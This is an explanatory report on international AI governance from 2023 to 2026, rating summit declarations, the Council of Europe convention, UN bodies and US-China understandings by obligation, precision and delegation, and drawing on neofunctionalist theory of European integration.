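# Whether step-by-step international AI agreements lead to binding oversight or stall when a powerful state refuses

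## What makes an agreement binding, and how one state can block it

International agreements on artificial intelligence range from declarations that ministers endorse at the end of a summit to treaties that create duties under international law. States have made many non-binding agreements but very few binding ones. Agreements so far include summit declarations, a convention that one region drew up, a dialogue at the United Nations and understandings between national leaders. It is still unclear whether small agreements like these lead to binding rules that outsiders check, or go no further than the least willing powerful state will accept.

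There are four main answers. The first is that small steps lead to more, because each agreement leaves behind habits and institutions that the next can build on. The second, more pessimistic, is that the least willing power sets the limit, so later agreements mostly repeat the first. The third is that a group of willing states should start with strict rules among themselves and admit the rest later. The fourth is that the great powers must settle the whole matter at once, because partial deals leave out whatever matters most to them. These answers differ largely on how much one state can block, which depends partly on procedure.

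### How a treaty comes about

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out most of the procedure for making treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its name. A "memorandum" can therefore be binding if the states that made it meant to take on legal obligations. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, is now drafting guidance on how to tell whether an agreement is binding. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) reports that the commission's drafting committee regards a clause saying that a text is not legally binding as "normally sufficient" to settle the matter. The clause may not be sufficient if other parts of the text contradict it. Declarations, principles and pledges that states adopt without legal obligation are called soft law.

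A treaty usually starts with a negotiating mandate, a decision to begin talks that also sets their aims. Agreeing on the mandate can be the slowest part. For the treaty on the wildlife of the high seas, the UN General Assembly set up a working group in 2004, but only to study the subject. The Assembly did not call a conference to write a binding text until December 2017, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 19–20 June 2023* (2023). Governments thus took thirteen years to agree to write the treaty and another five and a half to agree on its text.

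Adopting a treaty settles its wording but does not bind any state to it. By default, every state that took part in the drafting must consent to adoption. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Many forums use consensus, under which a decision passes only if no participating state objects, but this does not require every state to support the text. The high seas treaty was adopted in June 2023 even though Russia listed its complaints and distanced itself from the consensus, because it did not demand a vote.

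States then sign the treaty. Where ratification is required, signing expresses a willingness to continue, as the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains. It also obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but it does not yet bind the state to the treaty. The state consents to the treaty's obligations by ratifying it, in many countries after a vote in parliament. A state may attach a reservation, which excludes or changes some provisions for itself, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would undercut the treaty's purpose.

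A treaty enters into force when the conditions in its text are met. If the text sets none, all the negotiating states must first consent to be bound. The high seas treaty required 60 ratifications and a 120-day wait, and it entered into force on 17 January 2026 (IISD, *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*, 2026). By then it had 83 parties and 145 signatories, so at least 62 signatories had no duty yet to carry it out. A treaty in force binds its parties, and they cannot use their domestic law to justify breaking it. It creates no obligations for other states without their consent, although a rule in it can also come to bind them as customary law.

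The rules for amending and leaving a treaty also matter a good deal to a step-by-step approach. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, and a party that refuses stays on the old terms. Strengthening a treaty can therefore split its members between old and new terms. A state may withdraw if the treaty's terms allow it or all the parties consent. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state generally has no right to leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right. A state leaving on either of those grounds must give at least twelve months' notice.

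### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) rates agreements on three scales instead of asking whether they are binding, yes or no, as lawyers tend to do. Obligation is how far a rule legally commits a state. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority states give to third parties, such as courts or inspectorates, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

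The example here is a hypothetical pledge by states to have companies test powerful AI models before release. Each row below changes the pledge on only one scale.

| Scale | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | "We encourage testing before release. This declaration creates no legal obligations." | "Each party shall endeavour, in light of its national circumstances, to require testing before release." | "Each party shall require testing before release." |
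| Precision | "Appropriate testing of advanced models" | "Testing of the largest models for serious risks, including help with making biological weapons" | "The tests in Annex A, at least 60 days before release, for every model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations" |
| Delegation | Each state judges its own conduct, and officials meet once a year to exchange views. | A secretariat collects test results from governments and publishes a report on each state. | Inspectors visit the companies, and a tribunal issues binding rulings that let other parties suspend trade benefits. |

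Obligation, precision and delegation can vary independently. A declaration could list the exact tests and deadline and still leave every state legally free to ignore them. Abbott and colleagues rate the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere high on obligation and precision, with almost no delegation. By contrast, they describe the 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security as moderately precise but explicitly not binding. Treaties also vary in how strongly they bind their parties. The UN climate convention requires measures against emissions, but only after each party has considered its own priorities and circumstances. Most arms control treaties let a party leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

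Oversight is binding, on these scales, when it ranks high on obligation and delegation, meaning that states have a legal duty, someone other than the state checks compliance, and a breach has consequences. The secretariat in the middle column falls short because publicity is its only means of pressure. Abbott and colleagues define "hard" law in much the same way, requiring at least obligation and delegation to be high. High precision is not required, because a vague rule is easy to dodge mainly when the state interprets it for itself. A court or agency with real authority can make a vague rule precise over time, as the European courts did with the competition rules in the Treaty of Rome. Detailed rules can even be a way for states to delegate less. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that high precision counts towards legalization but may indicate a low level of delegation.

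The delegation scale leaves out oversight by a rival state. Abbott and colleagues rate the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union as low on it because no third party had authority over them. But two rivals can give each other the right to inspect. If a treaty does this and a breach has consequences, the rival does most of what an international inspectorate would do, and the treaty deserves a higher place than the scale gives it.

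*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argues that governments, firms and activists often have good reasons to prefer softer forms of agreement, so a low score need not reflect a lack of courage. Soft law can also become binding. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was explicitly aspirational, but a later covenant turned much of its content into binding obligations, with modest institutions to oversee them. This single case is little evidence of whether AI declarations are likely to develop the same way.

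### Three ways to block

The political scientist George Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines a veto player as a decision-maker whose agreement a change in the status quo requires. He had national politics mainly in mind, where a president or a coalition party can hold up a law, but the idea carries over to states. In the European Union before 1987 an informal understanding had made unanimity the norm among ministers, so every government was a veto player. The Single European Act brought in qualified majority voting. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and Tsebelis credits the new rules with the completion of the single market within five years. (The governments did first have to sign the act that took their vetoes away.)

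In his model, change is harder when there are more veto players and when their preferences are further apart. A small example shows why distance matters more than the number of veto players. Possible AI rules can be placed on a line, where 0 means no rules and higher numbers mean stricter ones. Without a new agreement, every state gets 0, so each state accepts any proposal closer to its favourite point than 0 is. A state whose favourite is 2 accepts anything below 4, a state at 5 anything below 10, and a state at 9 anything below 18. If all three hold vetoes, nothing at 4 or above can pass. Removing the veto of the state at 5 changes nothing, because the state at 2 already blocks everything that state would, but removing the veto of the state at 2 instead raises the limit to 10.

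A state can gain such a veto in three ways, and the way it does so affects how other states can respond.

A state can block an agreement by objecting in a forum that works by consensus. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, for example, any single country can thwart an agreement, according to the Associated Press report in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The veto applies only in that forum, so other states can sometimes take the text elsewhere. When India refused to join a consensus on the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, Australia took the identical text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it within three weeks.

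A state can also block a treaty by refusing to ratify it, if the treaty requires that state's ratification to enter into force. The test ban treaty lists 44 states that must all ratify it. *History of the Treaty*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), names nine that have not, including the United States, China, Russia and India. The treaty therefore remains out of force despite 178 ratifications, the count in the 2025 conference declaration published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan. Drafters can avoid this kind of veto with a different clause. The high seas treaty, for example, needed ratification by any 60 states. The test ban treaty's drafters may have had a reason for their list, though, since a test ban without the states most able to test would achieve much less.

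A state can also block an agreement by staying out of it, if the agreement is worth little without that state. No rule gives it this veto. In 2021, diplomats argued that a ban on autonomous weapons would be of little use if dozens of states joined it and none of them made the weapons (Anews, *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots*, 2021). The invented testing pledge would have the same problem if most of the companies training powerful models were in a country outside it. Changing the forum or drafting a better clause does not help. How much an agreement is worth without the absent state remains an open question. Campaigners for a weapons ban, who point to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, put that value far higher than the diplomats did.

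### Telling a stall from a slow process

Treaties are slow to enter into force even when no state is blocking them, so the number of years that have passed is a poor way to judge whether a process has stalled. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took more than 12 years to go from adoption to entry into force, according to the University of New South Wales (UNSW, 2025). *The high seas biodiversity treaty*, from the French policy institute IDDRI, gives an average of four years from signature to entry into force for recent environmental agreements.

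A better test is whether obligation, precision or delegation has risen since the previous step. If any of them has, the process is moving, even after a long gap. It has stalled if states keep meeting and adopting texts without raising any of the three. The agreements to protect the ozone layer pass this test easily. They began in 1985 with a binding but very general convention, gained precise rules two years later, and afterwards added a procedure for dealing with states that fail to comply. Levels can also fall, as Abbott and colleagues think they did when governments moved from fixed to floating exchange rates.

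Talks that have not yet produced a text can be assessed by how their mandates change. The mandate for the high seas talks progressed from studying the issues in 2004, to a package in 2011 that mentioned a possible agreement, to a recommendation in 2015 that states develop a legally binding one. Judged only by finished rules, these talks would have looked like a failure for most of two decades.

The test can mislead in two directions. It measures an agreement's form but not its depth, meaning how much the agreement changes what states would otherwise have done. Scores can therefore stay flat while the rules tighten. Abbott and colleagues cite the whaling agreements, whose level of legalization stayed about constant while the substance of the rules changed. Scores may also rise on all three scales because the states that objected have left, so a rise means more when breadth, the number of relevant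 states in the agreement, has held up.

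## The AI agreements that exist at the end of 2026

No AI-specific treaty yet obliges any state to change how it develops or uses AI. The table shows where the main agreements fall on the three scales. Legal force represents obligation, and the last column represents delegation.

| Agreement | Who joined | Who stayed out | Legal force | Precision | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Countries outside the invited group | None | Low | No one |
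| Seoul statements, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers); 16 companies separately | China | None | Low for states, middle for companies | No one |
| Council of Europe convention, open since September 2024 | 21 signatories; only the EU has ratified (23 October 2026) | China and Russia; the US has signed only | Binding on parties, but not in force | Low | A conference of the parties, working from their own reports |
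| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | US, UK | None | Low | No one |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | All UN members, without a vote | The US later voted against the panel's membership | Creates two bodies, no duties on AI | Low | The panel assesses evidence, not states |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, including the US and China | Over half the world's countries | None | Low | No one |
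| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 38 founding members | US, the rest of the G7, EU countries | Binding, but about running an organisation | Low | No checks among its published aims |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | US, China | All others | None | Low | No one |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries, ten companies | US, China, Google, Meta | None | Low | Outside testers of companies, "where appropriate" |
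| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | US, China | All others | None, and unwritten | Low | No one |

### Four summits

The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The governments there declared that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together, but they took on no duties. The most lasting result was probably a scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which has since appeared in new editions.

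The promises became more specific in Seoul six months later. Sixteen companies pledged to publish the level of risk at which they would refuse to develop or release a model. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work on shared risk thresholds in time for the next summit. China took part in Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement.

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no such thresholds. About 60 countries, this time including China, endorsed a statement on making AI inclusive and sustainable. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

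A year later in New Delhi, both governments endorsed a declaration built around voluntary initiatives, many of them about wider access to AI. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said there, "We totally reject global governance of AI." His government's endorsement is therefore weak evidence that it had changed its mind. More likely, the hosts had written a declaration that contained nothing the United States would refuse.

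The number of endorsers roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi. Obligation and delegation stayed at the lowest level throughout, while precision rose slightly in Seoul and fell back in Paris. By the test in the previous section, the summits have stalled. They may still have mattered in other ways, such as by encouraging governments to set up institutes that test AI models. But each institute answers to its own government and has no authority to check another state.

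### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has produced the only treaty so far that sets general duties on AI. The United States, Canada, Japan and several other non-members helped draft it.

The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Council of the European Union, 2024) requires each party to take measures to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. Parties must assess and reduce risks, give people whose rights an AI system has violated a way to seek a remedy, and consider whether some uses need a ban. These obligations are real but very general. The text leaves the choice of measures to each party and contains no technical tests or thresholds that governments must impose on developers.

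The treaty's duties apply in full only to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party must "address" the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party declares which option it has chosen and can amend the declaration later.

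This choice was the main concession that kept the United States in the talks. American negotiators wanted the treaty to cover only the public sector, while the European Commission wanted it to cover companies too. The other negotiators also agreed, at Washington's request, to draft the treaty in government-only sessions, which shut out campaign groups.

The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. The EU's own AI Act has a similar exclusion, so it would be unfair to attribute the treaty's exclusion to the United States alone. Research and development is also exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that is training a powerful model but has not released it may therefore fall outside the treaty, even in a country that has chosen the stricter option for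 companies.

The United States signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, under President Biden, but has not ratified. The concession of looser terms on companies has so far secured only that signature, and the terms are now open to every other party too. At the end of 2026 this looks like a poor bargain, though it could still prove worthwhile if a later administration ratifies, and a stricter text might have kept away some of the other non-European states.

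Ratification has been slow everywhere else too. The treaty can enter into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and a further wait of at least three months. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania's signature a month later brought the number of signatures to 21, according to a second Council of Europe notice (2026). On 23 October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed only the EU's ratification. Since the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, all three required member-state ratifications were still missing. Even if four states had ratified the next day, the treaty could not have entered into force before February 2027.

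The Hungarian business site Portfolio offers two explanations for the delay in ratifying the treaty in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Ratifying takes more work than signing, since ministries may first have to check national law. Governments may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of member governments that would interpret the treaty and monitor how each party carries it out. Portfolio also cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's term "expressive hard law" for a treaty that is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Signatories already get credit for supporting binding rules, which weakens their incentive to go further, although this does not explain why the EU did.

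The EU may have had less to lose because it had already passed a detailed law, the AI Act. Its declaration, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, commits it to applying the treaty to companies through that Act. This gives the treaty precise content inside the EU, but companies there face much the same rules as they would have without it. Norway has promised to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The database had no declaration on companies from any other signatory, so it remains unclear what the treaty would require of companies in the United States, Britain or Japan.

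Once in force, the treaty would rank between low and middle on delegation. Parties must report on their own measures within two years of joining, and periodically after that. They must also set up independent bodies at home to oversee compliance. The Conference of the Parties can discuss the reports and make recommendations, but as Portfolio points out, it is not a court and cannot impose sanctions. Adding stronger checks later would be difficult because an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so each new party is one more that could block a change. A group of parties could, however, write a separate protocol.

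### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, without a vote. Neither body can make rules. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and assess research on the opportunities and risks of non-military AI. The Assembly asked them for reports that inform policy without prescribing it. The dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027, and asked the co-chairs to summarise the discussion.

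Agreement broke down when the Assembly appointed the panel's experts in February 2026. It approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, but the panel went ahead because the Assembly votes by majority and the United States has no veto there. The vote shows that other states can outvote the United States on an AI matter. This was an easy case, though, because the panel has no authority over any government and so places little burden on a state that objects to it.

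On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres cannot open treaty negotiations himself. For a treaty, member states must first agree on a mandate for talks, which alone can take years, and the resolution that set up the panel and the dialogue does not contain one. A declaration might well meet the deadline, but it would not by itself create oversight.

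### A Chinese-led organisation and a French-led call

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, which links the communications authorities of former Soviet states. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Cuba, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, by the count in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu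 Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman in Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026).

No G7 member or EU country was among the first 29 signatories of the Chinese-led agreement, as the opinion article *Waico* notes in Singapore's The Business Times. The division is not complete, since Georgia has signed both that agreement and the Council of Europe's convention. China has also invited the European Commission to join the Chinese-led agreement, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which relies on anonymous sources in the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. The EU has meanwhile joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains.

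The founding agreement is a treaty, and governments are accepting it quickly. Cao and Sun report that China was the first to ratify it. The Russian government accepted it on 18 November, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. It is less clear whether the agreement is in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date of both the agreement and the Russian decree accepting it, though it seems more likely to be the date of the decree.

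Moving quickly is easier here because members promise so little about their own AI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. According to Klerk.ru, its work is to help countries share technology, coordinate national strategies and run joint research and education projects. The Chinese spokesman emphasised practical cooperation and training for global South countries. RCC also lists safe and ethical AI among the aims, and members could one day use the organisation to write common standards. But the published aims do not limit what a member may build or provide for inspections. The agreement ranks high on obligation only in the sense that it legally commits members to an organisation.

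France took almost the opposite approach with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. It has few signatories and is directly about safety, but it has no legal force. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". That phrase puts the call near the bottom of the precision scale. The signatories also set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so much of the most advanced AI development falls outside the call. Still, outside testing is a form of checking that governments did not agree to in any of the summit declarations, and the leading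 companies that signed the call could make it meaningful if they chose to.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

In September 2026 President Trump hosted President Xi in Washington. The two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

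The channel could be useful in an emergency, for example if an AI system from one country damaged networks in the other and each government had to decide whether the damage was deliberate. But the announcement only commits the two sides to creating it. The passage in the fact sheet does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. Trump had also kept expectations low before the summit, writing that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi, by contrast, spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control.

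The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November and reached an understanding about military AI on the 19th. The account of it comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it in a television interview the next day. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

Bessent's wording leaves the agreement's scope uncertain. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Only the first version clearly covers a drone choosing a target. It is also unclear whether "involved" means that an officer makes the decision or merely approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds.

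In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. The 2026 understanding covers far more military activity, but it is weaker in form because it has no text, so neither government can easily show that the other has broken it. Still, two American presidents from different parties have now accepted some version of the same principle with the same Chinese leader.

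On the same trip, Trump rejected international control of AI. He said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, VOA reports. He also said there that AI had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it", and he later spoke in favour of "reasonable" rules. These statements are compatible if he means national rules. Together with his officials' votes and speeches, they suggest that his government refuses oversight by international bodies but will make limited arrangements with Beijing, as long as each side judges its own conduct.

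### Which scales have risen since 2023

International AI agreements have become more binding since 2023, though mostly on paper. No international agreement then imposed binding duties specifically on AI, and there is now a finished convention with one ratification. The Council of Europe began studying a treaty in 2019 and set up the drafting committee in 2022, before the Bletchley summit, so the convention is better evidence that a standing organisation can move from a study to a treaty than that summit declarations lead to treaties. The Chinese-led organisation was also founded on a binding agreement, but that agreement does not restrain AI.

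The agreements have hardly become more precise. The clearest attempt to make them so came in Seoul, where governments promised shared thresholds, but they did not deliver them in Paris. The most precise rules in any of these agreements are the EU's, which it wrote for itself.

Governments have delegated slightly more authority to international bodies. A UN panel can now assess evidence without each state's approval, and the convention will add a body that reviews national reports if it enters into force. None of the agreements gives anyone the right to inspect a state's AI projects or sets a penalty for a breach.

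The rise in obligation looks even smaller when one considers which countries have joined each agreement. China has not joined the Council of Europe's convention, which the United States has signed but not ratified, and the United States has not joined the Chinese-led organisation. Both countries have accepted the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, the resolution that created the UN panel and their own 2026 understandings, but none of these binds either country to any rule on AI.

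## The view that small steps lead to binding rules

Supporters of gradual agreement can accept that record and still be hopeful. In 1950 western Europe had no joint executive or court for its economies. Six countries then put their coal and steel industries under common management, and by the end of the decade they had a joint executive, a court and a plan for a common market. The strongest case for small steps, which generalises from this history, is that a limited agreement creates problems, interest groups and officials that push governments towards another agreement, so governments eventually accept more than they would have signed at the start.

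### Three kinds of spillover

The political theorist David Mitrany developed an older version of the idea, called functionalism. He expected experts from different countries to solve practical problems together through joint bodies, and the people who benefited to slowly shift their loyalty from their governments to those bodies. The political scientist Ernst Haas (1958), in *The Uniting of Europe*, kept the gradual method but gave a larger role to organised interests and to the officials who ran the new institutions. His case study was the European Coal and Steel Community, and his theory became known as neofunctionalism.

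Its central idea is spillover, in which cooperation in one field creates pressure to cooperate in others or to strengthen the common institutions. *Neofunctionalism* (Niemann and Schmitter, 2009) distinguishes three kinds. Haas and Leon Lindberg described these mechanisms, and later scholars named them.

Functional spillover occurs when governments cannot get the benefit of one joint task without taking on another. Suppose several countries abolish their tariffs on coal. If one country's railways still charge more to carry foreign coal than domestic coal, the higher rate acts as a tariff. The governments must then agree on railway rates too, or accept that a barrier to trade in coal remains. Such links multiply as cooperation extends to more fields of policy. Four fields have six possible pairings, and eight fields have 28.

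The pressure works only if governments believe in it. When the European Union set out to remove border checks between its members, officials argued that it would also need common rules on visas and asylum, since anyone admitted by one country could travel on to the rest. Governments accepted this argument, although Niemann and Schmitter think it was weaker than it looked because those borders had always been easy to cross.

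Political spillover works through interest groups. Once a joint authority sets the rules for steel, steel firms and unions have a reason to lobby that authority as well as their own government. Those that benefit then ask for more integration, and governments start to hear these demands from their own voters and industries. Lindberg added that the thousands of civil servants who met regularly in European committees got used to looking for joint solutions.

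Cultivated spillover is the work of the institution's own staff. Governments that bargain without a mediator tend to settle on whatever the most reluctant of them will accept. An institution with its own experts and the right to make proposals can mediate by combining several issues, so that each government trades something it cares about less for something it cares about more. The staff are keen to find such deals partly because they personally benefit from a larger mandate.

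Small steps can lead to binding rules even when governments don't want a political union. But the governments must either overlook the later consequences of a first step or care more about its immediate benefits, and sometimes they do neither. In the EU's treaty talks of 1996 and 1997, several governments saw advantages in letting the EU negotiate trade in services on their behalf. Some of them feared that the European Commission would use this power to open services inside the EU as well, and that fear helped defeat the proposal.

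### From coal and steel to a common market

The Coal and Steel Community began because Germany's neighbours worried that, as it recovered, it would use its dominance in coal and steel to hold back their reconstruction or to rearm. In 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed a joint authority over both industries. The treaty that six countries signed in 1951 created a High Authority, which took decisions by majority and could fine firms. A Council of Ministers had to approve the High Authority's policy measures, and a court settled disputes. The Community covered very little of the economy, but it delegated far more authority than any AI agreement does today.

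In 1957 the same six governments signed a treaty for a European Economic Community, with a customs union and a common farm policy. They completed the customs union ahead of schedule. Events seemed to prove Haas right, and he predicted that a political community would emerge before the new treaty's twelve-year transition period ended.

That did not happen, and the first step may have been less successful than he thought. Alter and Steinberg (2007) point out in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* that when the members ceremonially opened their coal market in 1953, there were no tariffs or quotas on coal to remove. Governments kept helping their own producers, often against the rules. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that most firms were ignoring its price rules and decided to tolerate deviations of up to 2.5 percent. French and Italian steelmakers challenged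 the decision and the court struck it down, but the High Authority was the only participant that the court reliably held to the treaty.

Even the railway example counts against the theory. Discriminatory freight rates kept giving local producers a hidden subsidy, which created pressure for further integration, as functional spillover predicts. But governments chose to tolerate the problem and rejected a proposed transport community.

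Europe's second treaty covered more subjects, but it also gave the common institutions less power to enforce their rules. The High Authority could fine firms and withhold payments, while the new Commission could only take a government to court for a ruling that it had failed to meet its obligations. Alter and Steinberg interpret this as deliberate, arguing that after five years with the first set of institutions, governments wanted the next to be weaker.

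Negotiators used the first treaty's text as a model for the second, and they copied a procedure that lets national courts ask the European court how to interpret European law. The court later used such cases to establish that European law overrides national law. Philippe Schmitter, a former student of Haas, concedes in *Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (2002) that neofunctionalists had paid too little attention to the court, whose contribution he calls major but unexpected. The court's history is probably the best evidence in the European record that a small early step can lead to binding oversight, though this depended on the step including a court.

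The later history of steel supports a different lesson from spillover theory, which relies on authority building up over time. In 1959, with coal in oversupply, the High Authority asked for the emergency powers that the treaty provided. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands wanted its help, but France, West Germany and Italy refused. In 1981 governments agreed to use those powers for steel, and the Commission imposed compulsory production quotas. By then, years of expensive national rescues had failed, and governments were glad to let officials in Brussels take the blame for closures. Alter and Steinberg also point to the treaty's scheduled expiry in 2002, which let governments hand over unusual powers without fearing that the Commission would keep them.

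### Hoffmann's objection and two French refusals

The six governments had tried much earlier to extend their cooperation from coal to defence. In 1952 they signed a treaty for a European Defence Community, which would have created a European army. The French National Assembly rejected it in August 1954, which also ended plans for a political community.

Stanley Hoffmann, one of Haas's leading critics, argued in the 1960s that economic integration does not lead to security integration in the way the theory requires. A government can accept a loss on coal in return for a gain on wheat, but it is much harder to think of a gain that would make up for losing control over its defence. Hoffmann also thought that neofunctionalists underestimated nationalism, and that pressures from outside Europe would divide the member states because each would respond differently.

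President Charles de Gaulle seemed to confirm this in 1965. The Commission had proposed the kind of package that cultivated spillover calls for. It tied the financing of the common farm policy, which France badly wanted, to revenues under European control and more budgetary power for the European Parliament, which de Gaulle opposed. Treaty rules would also soon have extended majority voting. De Gaulle withdrew his ministers from Council meetings for about seven months. The boycott ended in January 1966 with an understanding that when a government claimed a very important interest, talks should continue until all agreed. As a result, unanimity was the norm until the 1980s.

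Neofunctionalists reply that neither refusal stopped the process for good. The defence treaty failed in 1954, and the economic treaty followed three years later. After the boycott, the Community eventually regained momentum with the single market programme of the 1980s, when large European companies pressed for one set of rules to replace twelve. This is a fair answer over the long term, but Stumpf (2010), in *The further development of Neofunctionalism until the early 1970s*, notes that the treaties had no major revision between the boycott and the Single European Act of 1986. A process that takes twenty years to recover may be of little help with AI, which changes every few months.

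The evidence so far favours Hoffmann's view on defence. EU countries have cooperated more closely on defence over time, but seventy years after the vote in Paris each still commands its own forces.

### Schmitter's seven outcomes

By the mid-1970s Haas himself had called the theory obsolete. Schmitter (1970) had tried to save it in *A Revised Theory of Regional Integration* by giving up the claim that spillover was automatic. He treated integration as a series of crises. In each crisis, governments reconsider the scope of cooperation (the range of issues they handle jointly) and its level (how much authority the joint institutions have). Changing either, both or neither gives seven possible outcomes. The definitions below follow Stumpf's summary. The examples are invented and start from an international body that publishes advice on testing AI models.

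| Outcome | Scope | Level | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Up | Up | The body takes on AI chips as well, and can now order tests. |
| Spill-around | Up | Same | Governments set up further advisory bodies for chips and military AI. |
| Build-up | Same | Up | The body still covers only model testing, but can order tests. |
| Retrenchment | Down | Up | The body gives up part of its subject, and can order tests in the rest. |
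| Muddle-about | Up | Down | The body may discuss chips too, but loses the right to publish advice. |
| Spill-back | Down | Down | Governments cut the body's subjects and powers, or close it. |
| Encapsulation | Same | Same | The body goes on publishing advice, with minor changes. |

Schmitter considered encapsulation the most likely outcome of any given crisis, because the organisation provides a useful service, its users are content, its few officials like their routines, and outsiders get used to it. He says there are hundreds and perhaps thousands of organisations like this. His model implies that a small agreement can stall because it works, since governments that consider their share of the benefits fair have no reason to reopen the terms. Moderate dissatisfaction leads to spillover, but governments pull out if the dissatisfaction is severe.

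The AI agreements made between 2023 and 2026 look most like spill-around, because governments have added subjects and institutions but hardly any authority. Schmitter describes spill-around as easy and attractive because there are always more uncontroversial subjects to set up a body for. The growing number of AI institutions is therefore poor evidence that binding oversight is coming.

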